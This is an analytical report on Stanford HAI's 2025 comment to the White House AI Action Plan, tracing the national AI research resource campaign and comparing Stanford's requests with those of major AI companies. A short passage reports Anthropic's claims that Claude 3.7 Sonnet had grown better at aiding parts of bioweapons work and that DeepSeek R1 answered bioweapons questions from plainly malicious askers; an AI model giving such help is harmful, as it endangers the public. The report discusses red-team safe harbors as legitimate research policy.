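# Stanford HAI's 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan

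## How the White House came to ask for comments, and who answered from Stanford

In a seven-page comment dated March 15, 2025, seven Stanford University scholars answered a White House call for ideas for a planned "AI Action Plan" (Stanford HAI, 2025). The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) led the work, and two more specialised Stanford groups joined it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered the same call in the same weeks, and the White House published its plan that July, so readers can compare the academics' proposals with the companies' and with the final plan.

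### From a revoked order to an open request

Donald Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025, and revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. The order, number 14110 of October 30, 2023, was one of 78 directives that Trump cancelled together in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) later summarized the Biden approach as government-wide coordination, safeguards against harms from AI, and more capacity inside agencies. The new administration saw that approach as a set of burdensome requirements on private companies.

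Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave three advisers (for science, for AI and crypto, and for national security) 180 days, until July 22, to write a plan to carry out the policy. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that stood in the way of the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

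The White House budget office had a shorter deadline of 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. One of them had required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The government was already redrafting that rule when the Stanford scholars asked the administration to keep the post.

On February 6, 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) published a call for comments titled *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinated the plan but left collecting the comments to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) National Coordination Office. Because NITRD issued the notice through NSF, the Stanford submission opens by addressing NSF rather than the White House.

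OSTP asked for the "highest priority policy actions" for the plan and encouraged respondents to propose concrete ones. It suggested some twenty topics, including chips, data centres, energy, open source development, safety standards, research, procurement and export controls. In its notice, OSTP said that Biden's order had hampered innovation and that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. It did not ask whether respondents agreed with this change of direction. The Stanford scholars, like anyone else who wanted new duties for AI developers, had to make their case to officials who had already said they opposed most such duties.

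Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages, by March 15. Stanford used fewer than half of them.

### What a comment was worth

Comments on the plan did not bind the government. Under the notice's terms, a response could not become a contract, and OSTP promised only to consider it. Commenters have more protection when a federal agency proposes a regulation, because the law requires the agency to answer significant objections and a court can throw out the rule if it doesn't. Nobody could sue because the Action Plan left out a good suggestion, and the plan was in any case going to be advice to agencies without the force of law.

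OSTP also required each respondent to include a statement that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution". The published comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, has the statement at the top of its first page (CDT, 2025). HAI's posted copy of the Stanford submission lacks it, though the copy that went to NITRD may have had it. This clause makes influence harder to trace. Officials had no duty to credit ideas they took from comments, so a plan that cites no comments would not show whether they had read them closely or not at all.

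Sources give two figures for the number of comments. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's bulletin of March 21, gives 8,755. This fits the "more than 8,700" in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* (2025), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP's reporter took that figure from the Federal Register's website on March 18, when the government had not yet made any of the comments public. The page that NITRD (2025) put up on April 24 has 10,068 responses. This is the better number because it counts documents that the government published.

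The gap is odd, though. NITRD's staff had removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions before they counted, which should have made the total smaller, and it came out 1,313 larger. NITRD's page does not reconcile the two. One possible explanation is that the March figure covered only some of the routes by which comments arrived. The RFI asked for them by email or post, yet the country's largest teachers' union sent its comment through Regulations.gov, the government's general portal for public comments, according to NEA's *National Science Foundation's Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025). If the website's tally left out the emails, both numbers could be right. That is a guess. (The White House (2025) release announcing the comments has its own puzzle: it gives the comment period as seven weeks, when the RFI was open for a little over five. Seven is about right if one counts from the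 executive order.)

Most of the 10,068 comments came from private individuals. IAPP's *AI in every home* counted about 755 responses from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional associations and academics, and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom were worried about AI developers training models on copyrighted work. The Stanford scholars did not mention copyright. Their submission competed for attention with several hundred others from institutions. In a notice of April 29, NITRD (2025) said it would also consider the same responses when it rewrote the government's strategic plan for AI research.

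### The three Stanford bodies

HAI was founded in 2019 with two co-directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy. Li is the computer scientist who led ImageNet, a collection of labelled images used to develop much of modern deep learning, and Etchemendy is a philosopher and former Stanford provost. HAI funds research and runs a policy programme, which trains lawmakers and their staff and has tracked how well agencies carry out executive orders on AI since the first Trump administration. Caroline Meinhardt, Daniel Zhang, Jennifer King and Russell Wald, the executive director, were the four of the seven signatories who held policy or management posts at HAI.

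The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) studies large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its director, the computer scientist Percy Liang, signed the submission along with Rishi Bommasani, CRFM's "society lead" and then a doctoral candidate. CRFM publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The scholars used the index as evidence that disclosure need not burden developers much.

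The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) works on how government agencies use data and AI. Its director, the law professor Daniel E. Ho, was the seventh signatory. The lab's research includes a method for choosing which tax returns the Internal Revenue Service should audit, and a study of quality review at the board that hears veterans' appeals over benefits. This work explains why so much of a comment on AI strategy is about staffing and expertise inside agencies.

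The three are connected because HAI lists CRFM and RegLab among its centres, and Liang and Ho are also senior fellows at HAI. Li and Etchemendy did not sign the submission, but one of its main requests had started with them.

### The campaign for a national research resource

That request was for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme to give researchers outside the big technology companies access to data and compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI models). By March 2025, HAI had been pressing for it for more than five years.

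In October 2019, Li and Etchemendy published Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI*. It called for $120 billion over ten years, according to VentureBeat's *Stanford institute calls for $120 billion investment in U.S. AI ecosystem*, with annual spending of $7 billion on research, $3 billion on education and $2 billion on support for entrepreneurs. Around the same time, they began to call for what they then named a National Research Cloud, and HAI recruited the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to support it. Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource* describes the two as "one of the first" to call for it, while HAI's 2025 analysis says they were the first to champion it. Most of the evidence for who was first comes from Stanford, though VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) also credited them with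 the idea.

The argument was about who gets to do AI research. Etchemendy told Axios (*Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, 2020) that someone at a college in Kansas, for example, had no way to do this work. The cloud would give academics cheap computing and, under privacy protections, data that only the government holds, such as Medicare and veterans' records.

In a commentary for The Hill, several supporters of a research cloud, three of them with posts at HAI, acknowledged two objections to it. Critics of the large technology companies feared that it would give those companies even more power, presumably because the government would rent much of the computing from them. (Amazon's cloud division and Google both backed a June 2020 bill to plan the cloud.) Free-market critics thought the government should stay out and let companies offer academics credits on their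 existing services. The supporters proposed that the government pay for credits on commercial clouds in the short term while building public computing facilities for the long term, a plan that meets the first objection only if the facilities get built.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, directed NSF, in consultation with OSTP, to set up a task force to study whether a NAIRR was feasible and how to build one. The task force started in June 2021 with twelve members, including Li, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations.

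Stanford published its own design first. HAI and a policy lab at Stanford Law School released a blueprint for the research cloud on October 6, 2021, according to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021). Ho was the lead author, King was a coauthor, and Stanford HAI (2022) lists Wald as another. Three of the people who signed the 2025 submission were therefore recommending a programme they had helped to design. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) names Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the outside participants.

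The task force delivered its final report to the president and Congress in January 2023. In NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the members concluded that a NAIRR was both feasible and advisable, and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The money breaks down as follows:

| Item | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| Computing, data, training and software for users | $2.25 billion, as $750 million every two years |
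| An outside organisation to run the service | $55–65 million a year |
| External evaluation | $5 million a year |

Because hardware ages, the task force wanted a new round of equipment every two years, so that researchers would always have something close to the state of the art. It assumed that each round would last six years. A single agency would oversee an outside operator, which would run a common portal to machines and datasets belonging to many providers, with a separate secure zone for legally protected data. Congress would first have to authorise and fund the programme. Since that could take a while, the task force also described a pilot that agencies could start in parallel.

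Only the pilot went ahead. NSF launched it in 2024 and used it to provide computing and datasets to researchers and teachers, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing by House Science Committee staff. The briefing gives no figures for the pilot's budget or capacity, so it doesn't show how close the pilot came to the scale the task force had in mind.

Members of both parties backed the CREATE AI Act, which would have made the programme permanent. The House Science Committee approved it in 2024, but the bill lapsed, as all unpassed bills do, when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new version eleven days after the Stanford scholars filed their comment.

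The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give NSF a year to establish the NAIRR. A small NSF office with at least three full-time staff would oversee it and choose a non-governmental operator by competition, and the head of OSTP would chair a steering group of agencies. Researchers, teachers and students at US universities, including Stanford, and at nonprofits could use it, as could federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. It would have a free tier and could charge fees above that, and a "significant percentage" of the computing would go to projects mainly about topics such as privacy, ethics, safety and trustworthiness.

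The bill follows the task force's design closely, except that it specifies no amount of funding. The minimum computing, data and training that the NAIRR must offer are "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the short section on funding only allows the programme to accept private-sector donations of cash, services and property. The 2025 bill would thus create the institution that HAI had wanted since 2019, but leave the $2.6 billion to come from a later Congress or from company donations.

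## What Stanford asked for in March 2025

Policy staff and professors signed the submission: Caroline Meinhardt (HAI's policy research manager), Daniel Zhang (its senior manager for policy initiatives), Jennifer King (its privacy and data policy fellow), Wald, Liang, Bommasani and Ho. At least half of the 24 footnotes in the submission (Stanford HAI, 2025) cite work by Stanford researchers, often the signatories. Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information* (2025), a web page published two days after the filing, lists the four priorities: open models, scientific research, evidence-based safeguards, and expertise in government.

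### Open models

The scholars first asked the government not to impose broad restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Such models let researchers adapt a system to a special purpose, repeat one another's experiments and search for dangers, and the scholars thought they also increased competition. In support, they cited a 2024 conference paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the social effects of open models, and a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department.

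The scholars wanted research on secure ways of sharing models, benchmarks for responsible openness, and better tracking and security instead of restrictions. They also preferred these to "rigid liability frameworks", which they called impractical for open developers without saying why. The usual reason is that a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once strangers have copied it, so a strict rule could make the developer liable for uses it couldn't stop. But the same fact can support the opposite policy, because if nobody can recall a dangerous model, the best time to impose duties is before its release. The scholars partly allowed for this by accepting "targeted safeguards" against misuse and national security risks, but they gave no example.

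The submission argues that US restrictions on open models would slow China very little, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already build powerful models without depending on US openness. It also argues that restrictions would lead people around the world who want open models to switch from American ones to Chinese ones. DeepSeek's success shows that China need not wait for American releases, but it doesn't show how much Chinese developers learn from them, so the first claim is only partly proven. The second claim depends only on people wanting open models and Chinese companies continuing to publish them.

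Open weights also provide less transparency and reproducibility than the scholars' praise suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without it, outsiders can test a model but can't repeat its training.

### Research money and the national resource

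The scholars used historical examples to argue for steady federal research funding. Federal money helped pay for the image collection ImageNet, though the scholars did not mention that Li led the project. Academics also worked on the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the early internet protocols, which the scholars believed industry would not have pursued alone. They warned that without public money, US researchers would fall behind China's state-backed programmes and rely more on companies that want quick results.

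A few successes picked with hindsight show that public research can pay off enormously, but they don't show how often it does or what an extra billion dollars would buy. Stanford HAI's 2021 blueprint for a research cloud quoted a more useful estimate from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who found it hard to get the average return on innovation spending below $4 per dollar even on very conservative assumptions. That estimate covers innovation in general rather than AI, and the 2025 submission left it out.

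Their most specific request in this part was to establish and fully fund the NAIRR, which would provide government data as well as computing. To show the value of data, they cited RegLab's own studies of tax audits and veterans' appeals. For computing, they cited the Department of Energy's use of its supercomputers during the COVID-19 pandemic to search for drugs and study how the virus behaved.

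According to the Stanford HAI blueprint, the COVID-19 consortium's 43 members from universities, companies and government quickly provided 50,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and 6.8 million processor cores to nearly 100 projects. This shows that owners of big machines can pool them fast in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for the NAIRR, which would have to ration computing year after year among researchers with no common goal. The blueprint's only source for the consortium's results is a question-and-answer piece that the Energy Department published with one of its own under secretaries.

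### How large the computing gap is

The submission does not estimate how far universities lag behind companies, but Meinhardt, Zhang and Wald had helped to publish an estimate three months earlier. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) put companies' compute at over 1,000 times that of universities. It showed no calculation, but its main example gives about that ratio. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. The University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600, which would make the ratio about 580. Companies also use their chips to run products, so both ratios overstate the gap in computing for research.

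Newer figures, which use other measures, suggest that the gap has grown. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of AI supercomputing performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

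The newest account of the university side is *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* by two computing professors, Allen and Taufer (2026). They cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They also report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and academia produced none. For 2023, Klyman and colleagues counted 15 models from academia and 51 from industry.

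It's less clear how much good research the shortage prevents. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), the number of GPUs at an institution correlated only modestly with citations of its papers. Total processing power correlated more strongly, but some institutions with little computing still produced highly cited work. A study of leading language-processing conferences reached the conclusion in its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Neither result refutes the scholars, because published papers don't record the experiments that people never tried for lack of machines. Training a large model is the clearest case. But these studies make it hard to assume that more chips would bring proportionally better science.

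Funding is a bigger problem for the scholars' claim that a fully funded NAIRR would keep a few dominant corporations from controlling too much of AI development. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for an H100-class chip in November 2024. At that price, Meta's 350,000 chips would cost $7 billion to $10.5 billion, about three to four times the $2.6 billion that the federal task force wanted to spend on the whole NAIRR over six years. A programme of that size could greatly help a professor with four GPUs, but it could not give universities as much computing power as even one large company has.

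Ho, King and Wald described the research cloud more accurately in Stanford HAI's 2021 blueprint than in the 2025 submission they signed. They wrote in the blueprint that it would not "categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power within the tech ...".

### The objection that the money would go to cloud companies

AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study technology's social effects, feared that the NAIRR would strengthen the large technology companies, and advised against building shared infrastructure at all in a comment to the federal task force. They argued that for years the government could only license the infrastructure from those companies, which also supply the software tools that shape how researchers work. They quoted HAI's co-director, John Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be a "huge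 mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. They preferred to spend the money on scholarships and neglected fields of research, and cited work on AI in law, anthropology and history, which needs little computing.

Sarah Myers West of AI Now later described a related problem with the pilot in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). She said companies offered researchers free access to their models but often specified which researchers or topics could have it. Potential suppliers liked the original idea, and VentureBeat listed IBM and Nvidia among the backers of the 2020 bill.

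Stanford's reply, to rent first and build later, was based on a cost comparison. In their blueprint, Ho, King and Wald compared the five-year cost of Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with the cost of renting similar machines from Amazon at a 10% discount. Renting would cost 7.5 times as much under constant use and 2.8 times as much if use fluctuated a lot. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), Wald again said that the NAIRR should eventually rely more on federal machines.

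This is a good answer to the complaint about renting, at least at 2021 prices. It doesn't help with chips, because a public machine also needs them and, as the blueprint concedes, they come from a concentrated industry. But in 2025 the scholars asked for full funding without saying whether the government should build or rent, which is the central question in the dispute.

The 2025 submission also asked for something that Stanford itself would use. Klyman and colleagues suggested that well-funded academics could be a "more neutral arbiter" in AI policy than industry, but universities have a stake in research funding. The blueprint disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the law creating the task force, that Wald had done so personally, and that HAI received money and cloud computing from AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2025 submission contains no disclosure of interests.

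Universities like Stanford might gain the most. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the top research tier, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Those figures predate the NAIRR pilot. The blueprint's remedy was to give a basic computing allowance to every academic eligible to lead a federally funded project, with competitive grants only for those who needed more. The 2025 submission didn't repeat that proposal.

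### Safeguards that are supposed to be cheap

In the third part, the scholars asked for new duties on companies. They called for "low-cost, high-impact" safeguards, which they argued would build trust and so increase the use of AI. All three of their proposals aim to address a lack of reliable information about what AI systems can do and what risks they pose.

They began with transparency, saying that developers should disclose their business practices, the resources that go into their models, and the models' risks and limits. As evidence that this places little burden on developers, they cited rising scores on CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much computing it used for training, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. The index had two editions at the time. Wan, Klyman and colleagues, including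 Liang and Bommasani, have since published a third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |

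The rise that the scholars relied on has almost disappeared, but the editions are not directly comparable. For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They were designing the new set between January and March 2025, around the time Stanford made its submission. They also added companies with low scores, such as xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. The method also explains part of the earlier rise, because in 2024 companies could earn points for information they first published in their reports to the index.

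Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, and new indicators are unlikely to explain all of that. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to seven.

Even a lasting rise would have shown only that companies were willing to disclose some things, and they could pick the easy ones, so it would not have shown that disclosure is easy in general. Wan and colleagues list the costs of transparency as an open question. They gave companies four weeks to prepare a report, with up to two more on request. That is a small burden for a large developer, although one company declined because its team was too busy. The greater costs are probably legal and commercial. Training data is among the subjects companies are most secretive about, and copyright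 holders are suing them over it. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

The third edition gives the scholars a better argument for a different point, that the government should require disclosure. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle, and the researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a good one. They expect no improvement from market forces on several topics. The scholars had predicted a "race to the top" if standards applied broadly, and a voluntary index has not produced one. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee much other disclosure either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30.

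The second safeguard was adverse event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm or dangerous behaviour by AI. The scholars wanted it to cover actual incidents, such as a wrong diagnosis by a medical system, and more abstract worries, such as a model that could help to create a pathogen. Officials could then compare reports about the same system and notice a pattern that no single hospital or customer would see. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the president, had recommended such reporting in November 2023. The scholars cited as examples the reporting systems at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which they said had helped regulators at modest expense.

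Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. A count like this can rise because harm increases or because people report more of it, and a standard reporting system would make the two easier to tell apart. The comparison with the FDA is limited, though, because a medical device has a known maker whom the FDA can order to answer questions. If someone downloads an open model, alters it and causes harm with it, it's unclear who should file the report, and the original developer may never hear of the incident. The scholars asked for a policy that "mandates or incentivizes" reporting, but did not say whether it would be compulsory, who would have to report, or to which agency.

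The scholars were more definite about safe harbors for outside researchers. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behavior often has to provoke that behavior, which can break the company's terms of use. The company might close the researcher's account or sue, and a prosecutor might bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The scholars said that few companies protect such research, citing a February 2025 HAI brief. They wanted the government to make companies adopt both legal protection (a promise not to sue) and technical protection (a promise not to cut off access). They also wanted the Justice Department to commit to not prosecuting good-faith work.

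The department adopted a policy in 2022 against bringing charges over good-faith security research, so the second request would extend an existing practice. The extension matters because a test for bias or bad medical advice may not count as "security" research. Deciding who is acting in good faith is hard, since an attacker and a tester can type the same prompts, and the scholars offered no way to tell them apart. The 2025 transparency index has a new indicator on the subject, but it measures only whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, so a company could earn the point without promising evaluators much.

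### Expertise in government, and what the scholars left out

The last part draws on HAI's tracking of executive orders on AI. Its researchers had found that agencies carried out the orders unevenly, partly because nobody senior was in charge. The scholars therefore asked OSTP to keep the chief AI officers in federal agencies and broaden their role. Under the existing rules, these officers mainly checked compliance with risk requirements. The scholars wanted them to promote useful AI as well as protect citizens from harm.

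They also asked for steady funding, staff and computing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops methods for measuring and testing AI. They wanted agencies across government to train existing civil servants and borrow experts from universities for limited periods. They argued that an agency without its own experts has to let outside vendors do its core oversight work. That is a good reason, though borrowing academics would again give universities a larger role.

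The scholars cited a software industry group's count of more than 700 state AI bills in 2024 and agreed that inconsistent laws can create uncertainty. They proposed that federal officials and states share expertise with each other, as they already do in cybersecurity, and that NIST offer voluntary guidance. They did not ask for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, although OpenAI did that month. The scholars' approach would respect the states' autonomy, but a state could ignore the guidance, so a company might still face many different sets of rules.

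The scholars gave no dollar amount for any of these requests, including research funding. They cited the task force's report on the NAIRR but left out the NAIRR's cost. In 2019, by contrast, HAI had called for $120 billion. Leaving out the numbers may have made the requests easier for a cost-cutting administration to accept. It also let officials endorse the NAIRR or basic research without committing to a specific amount.

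The submission also does not cover immigration, copyright, energy or export controls, though OSTP had suggested the last two as topics. Its discussion of talent covers technical staff for federal agencies and the supply of future researchers at home, but not whether the United States should admit more from abroad.

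## What the AI companies asked for in the same month

The large AI companies devoted much of their submissions to the White House to energy, export controls and copyright, none of which the Stanford submission covers. Anthropic filed on March 6, 2025, and OpenAI and Google both filed on March 13, two days before Stanford. Like Stanford, the companies presented their requests as ways to stay ahead of China, and several wanted more computing power for researchers. But most of the companies that addressed state law and mandatory disclosure disagreed with the Stanford scholars.

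### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI first asked for relief from state laws. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, cited a count of 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He proposed that companies could volunteer to work with one office in the Commerce Department, possibly a remodelled AI Safety Institute (the department's body for testing advanced models). In return, the office would offer them secure places for testing, classified intelligence about threats and an easier path to government contracts. Participants would also get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of the most capable ("frontier") models.

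OpenAI didn't say what a company would have to do to keep the exemption. Since it wanted participation to be "purely voluntary", a company might escape binding state rules in return for unenforceable promises. The figure of 781 includes AI bills of every kind, but the exemption would cover only frontier security, so the figure overstates the problem OpenAI wanted solved. Lehane's one example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the previous September. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the Action Plan could at most have endorsed it.

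On copyright, OpenAI argued that training a model on protected work is fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because the model learns patterns and does not replace the original in the market. It added that Chinese developers would use the same data regardless, so the race would be "effectively over" if American companies could not. In *America crafts an AI action plan*, a Platformer columnist whose partner works at Anthropic found it absurd to claim that paying for licences would make America lose at once. OpenAI's requests were milder than its warning. It wanted officials to resist restrictive copyright rules abroad, take positions in lawsuits at home and open up more government data, but did not ask for a new copyright statute.

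OpenAI also wanted to loosen the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 Commerce Department rule that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI would have kept the tiers but opened the top one to any country that committed to democratic principles for AI and posed little risk of passing chips on. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of letting chips reach China or its allies. Lehane supported funding American data centres through tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund and government promises to buy computing. He also proposed a law as ambitious as the 1956 highway act to build transmission lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines.

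Anthropic (2025) forecast that AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It therefore wanted the government to be able to quickly test any powerful model, American or foreign, for uses such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It cited its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had become better at supporting parts of bioweapons development, and DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements with companies. It also said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. Neither OpenAI nor Google offered to accept mandatory testing.

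Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, while OpenAI mostly wanted wider sales. Anthropic's first target was Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text, which matters because newer training methods have a model generate large amounts of text and learn from the results. Buyers in middle-tier countries could also order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted to lower that limit because it feared that smugglers would use such orders.

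The company also asked for limits on exporting "certain model weights", without saying which ones or whether it meant open-weight models. Whether it did matters for the comparison with Stanford, because anyone abroad can download published weights, so a strict export rule would amount to a ban on publishing them. Anthropic's concern about theft is easier to reconcile with the scholars' position. A stolen model would give a rival what the chip controls were meant to deny it, so Anthropic proposed shared intelligence, faster security clearances and new security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models.

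Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year, with faster permits and the use of federal land.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is closer to Stanford's submission on research than OpenAI's or Anthropic's is. Google asked for larger and faster federal investment, prizes for unsolved problems in the physical and life sciences, and wide access for scientists to computing, data and advanced models. Of the three companies, only Google raised immigration, asking agencies to use their existing powers to help companies recruit and keep experts in fields such as AI and robotics.

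Like OpenAI, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and wanted training on public material to count as fair use. It complained that the diffusion rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers, including Google. It supported voluntary government tests of the most capable models and proposed that other countries accept the results, so that companies would not have to repeat the tests in each market.

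Google also argued that developers should not be liable when customers misuse a model, because developers often can't see or control what customers do. That reasoning fits open models well, and the scholars had opposed rigid liability rules for them. It fits Google's own hosted models less well, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and cut off customers.

### Meta and Microsoft

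Meta gave its filing to Platformer, whose columnist reported that it mostly defended open models. Meta opposed export controls on them, arguing that controls would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. The Stanford scholars made nearly the same argument, though Meta had its own Llama models to protect. Meta didn't mention, the columnist noted, that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. This is also a problem for the scholars' argument, because it shows that Chinese developers benefit from American releases, though not how much worse off they would have been with only Chinese models.

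Meta also wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. Such an order could tell agencies what position to take but could not bind the courts, which decide fair use cases. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* reports that Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models and warned that differing state rules would raise costs.

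Microsoft wanted faster permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electric grid, training for workers and access to publicly funded data. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), which drew on a summary of the filing, the company also supported NIST and bills like the CREATE AI Act, which would make the NAIRR permanent. No such bill was before Congress in mid-March, so Microsoft was supporting the idea rather than a pending bill.

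### The requests side by side

In the table, "silent" means that a filing does not mention the subject, not that the company opposes it. The columns for Meta and Microsoft are based on press accounts, so "not reported" means only that the journalists did not mention the subject.

| Subject | Stanford | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public research compute | Fund the NAIRR fully | Require AI companies to give compute to public universities | Silent | Wide access for scientists; work with national labs | Not reported | Bills like the CREATE AI Act |
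| Research funding | Sustained federal funding for basic research | Silent, except on models for national security | Silent, except on defence and intelligence | More federal funding, paid out faster | Not reported | Not reported |
| Open models | No broad restrictions | Both open and closed models | No general position; test openly released models | Silent | No restrictions; federal agencies should use them | Not reported |
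| State laws | Cooperation and voluntary guidance | Preemption for companies in a voluntary partnership | Silent | Preemption for frontier models | Warned that differing rules raise costs | Not reported |
| Mandatory transparency | In favour | Silent; voluntary sharing with government | Encourage disclosure, no explicit mandate | Against broad mandates | Not reported | Not reported |
| Outside testing | Protection for independent researchers | Voluntary government testing | Government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary government testing; more private evaluators | Not reported | Not reported |
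| Export controls | Silent on chips | Keep three tiers, with more countries in the top one | Tighter on chips and some model weights | Lighter burden on cloud companies, better enforcement | None on open models | Not reported |
| Energy | Silent | Faster permits, new transmission, public finance | 50 more gigawatts by 2027 | Permit and grid reform | Not reported | Faster permits and a stronger grid |
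| Copyright | Silent | Training as fair use | Silent | Fair use and exceptions for data mining | Executive order on fair use | Not reported |
| Immigration | Silent | Silent | Silent | Use existing powers to recruit experts | Not reported | Not reported |

### Research computing by different means

OpenAI's plan for universities is the most surprising entry in the table, because it would place a requirement on AI companies, including OpenAI. In a list of infrastructure ideas, Lehane proposed "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities". One state might then set up a centre for AI in farming, for example, and another might work on electricity grids.

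Under OpenAI's plan, the companies would pay, and private universities, including Stanford, would get nothing. Taxpayers would fund most of the NAIRR, and researchers at public and private universities could apply to use it. OpenAI's stated purpose was to train workers for local industries, whereas the scholars wanted to support basic research and independent study of AI. OpenAI did not define a "meaningful" amount or say which companies would owe it or who would enforce the requirement. If companies could pay in credits for their own products, the plan would also be open to Sarah Myers West's complaint about the NAIRR pilot, that donors get to choose which researchers and topics they support.

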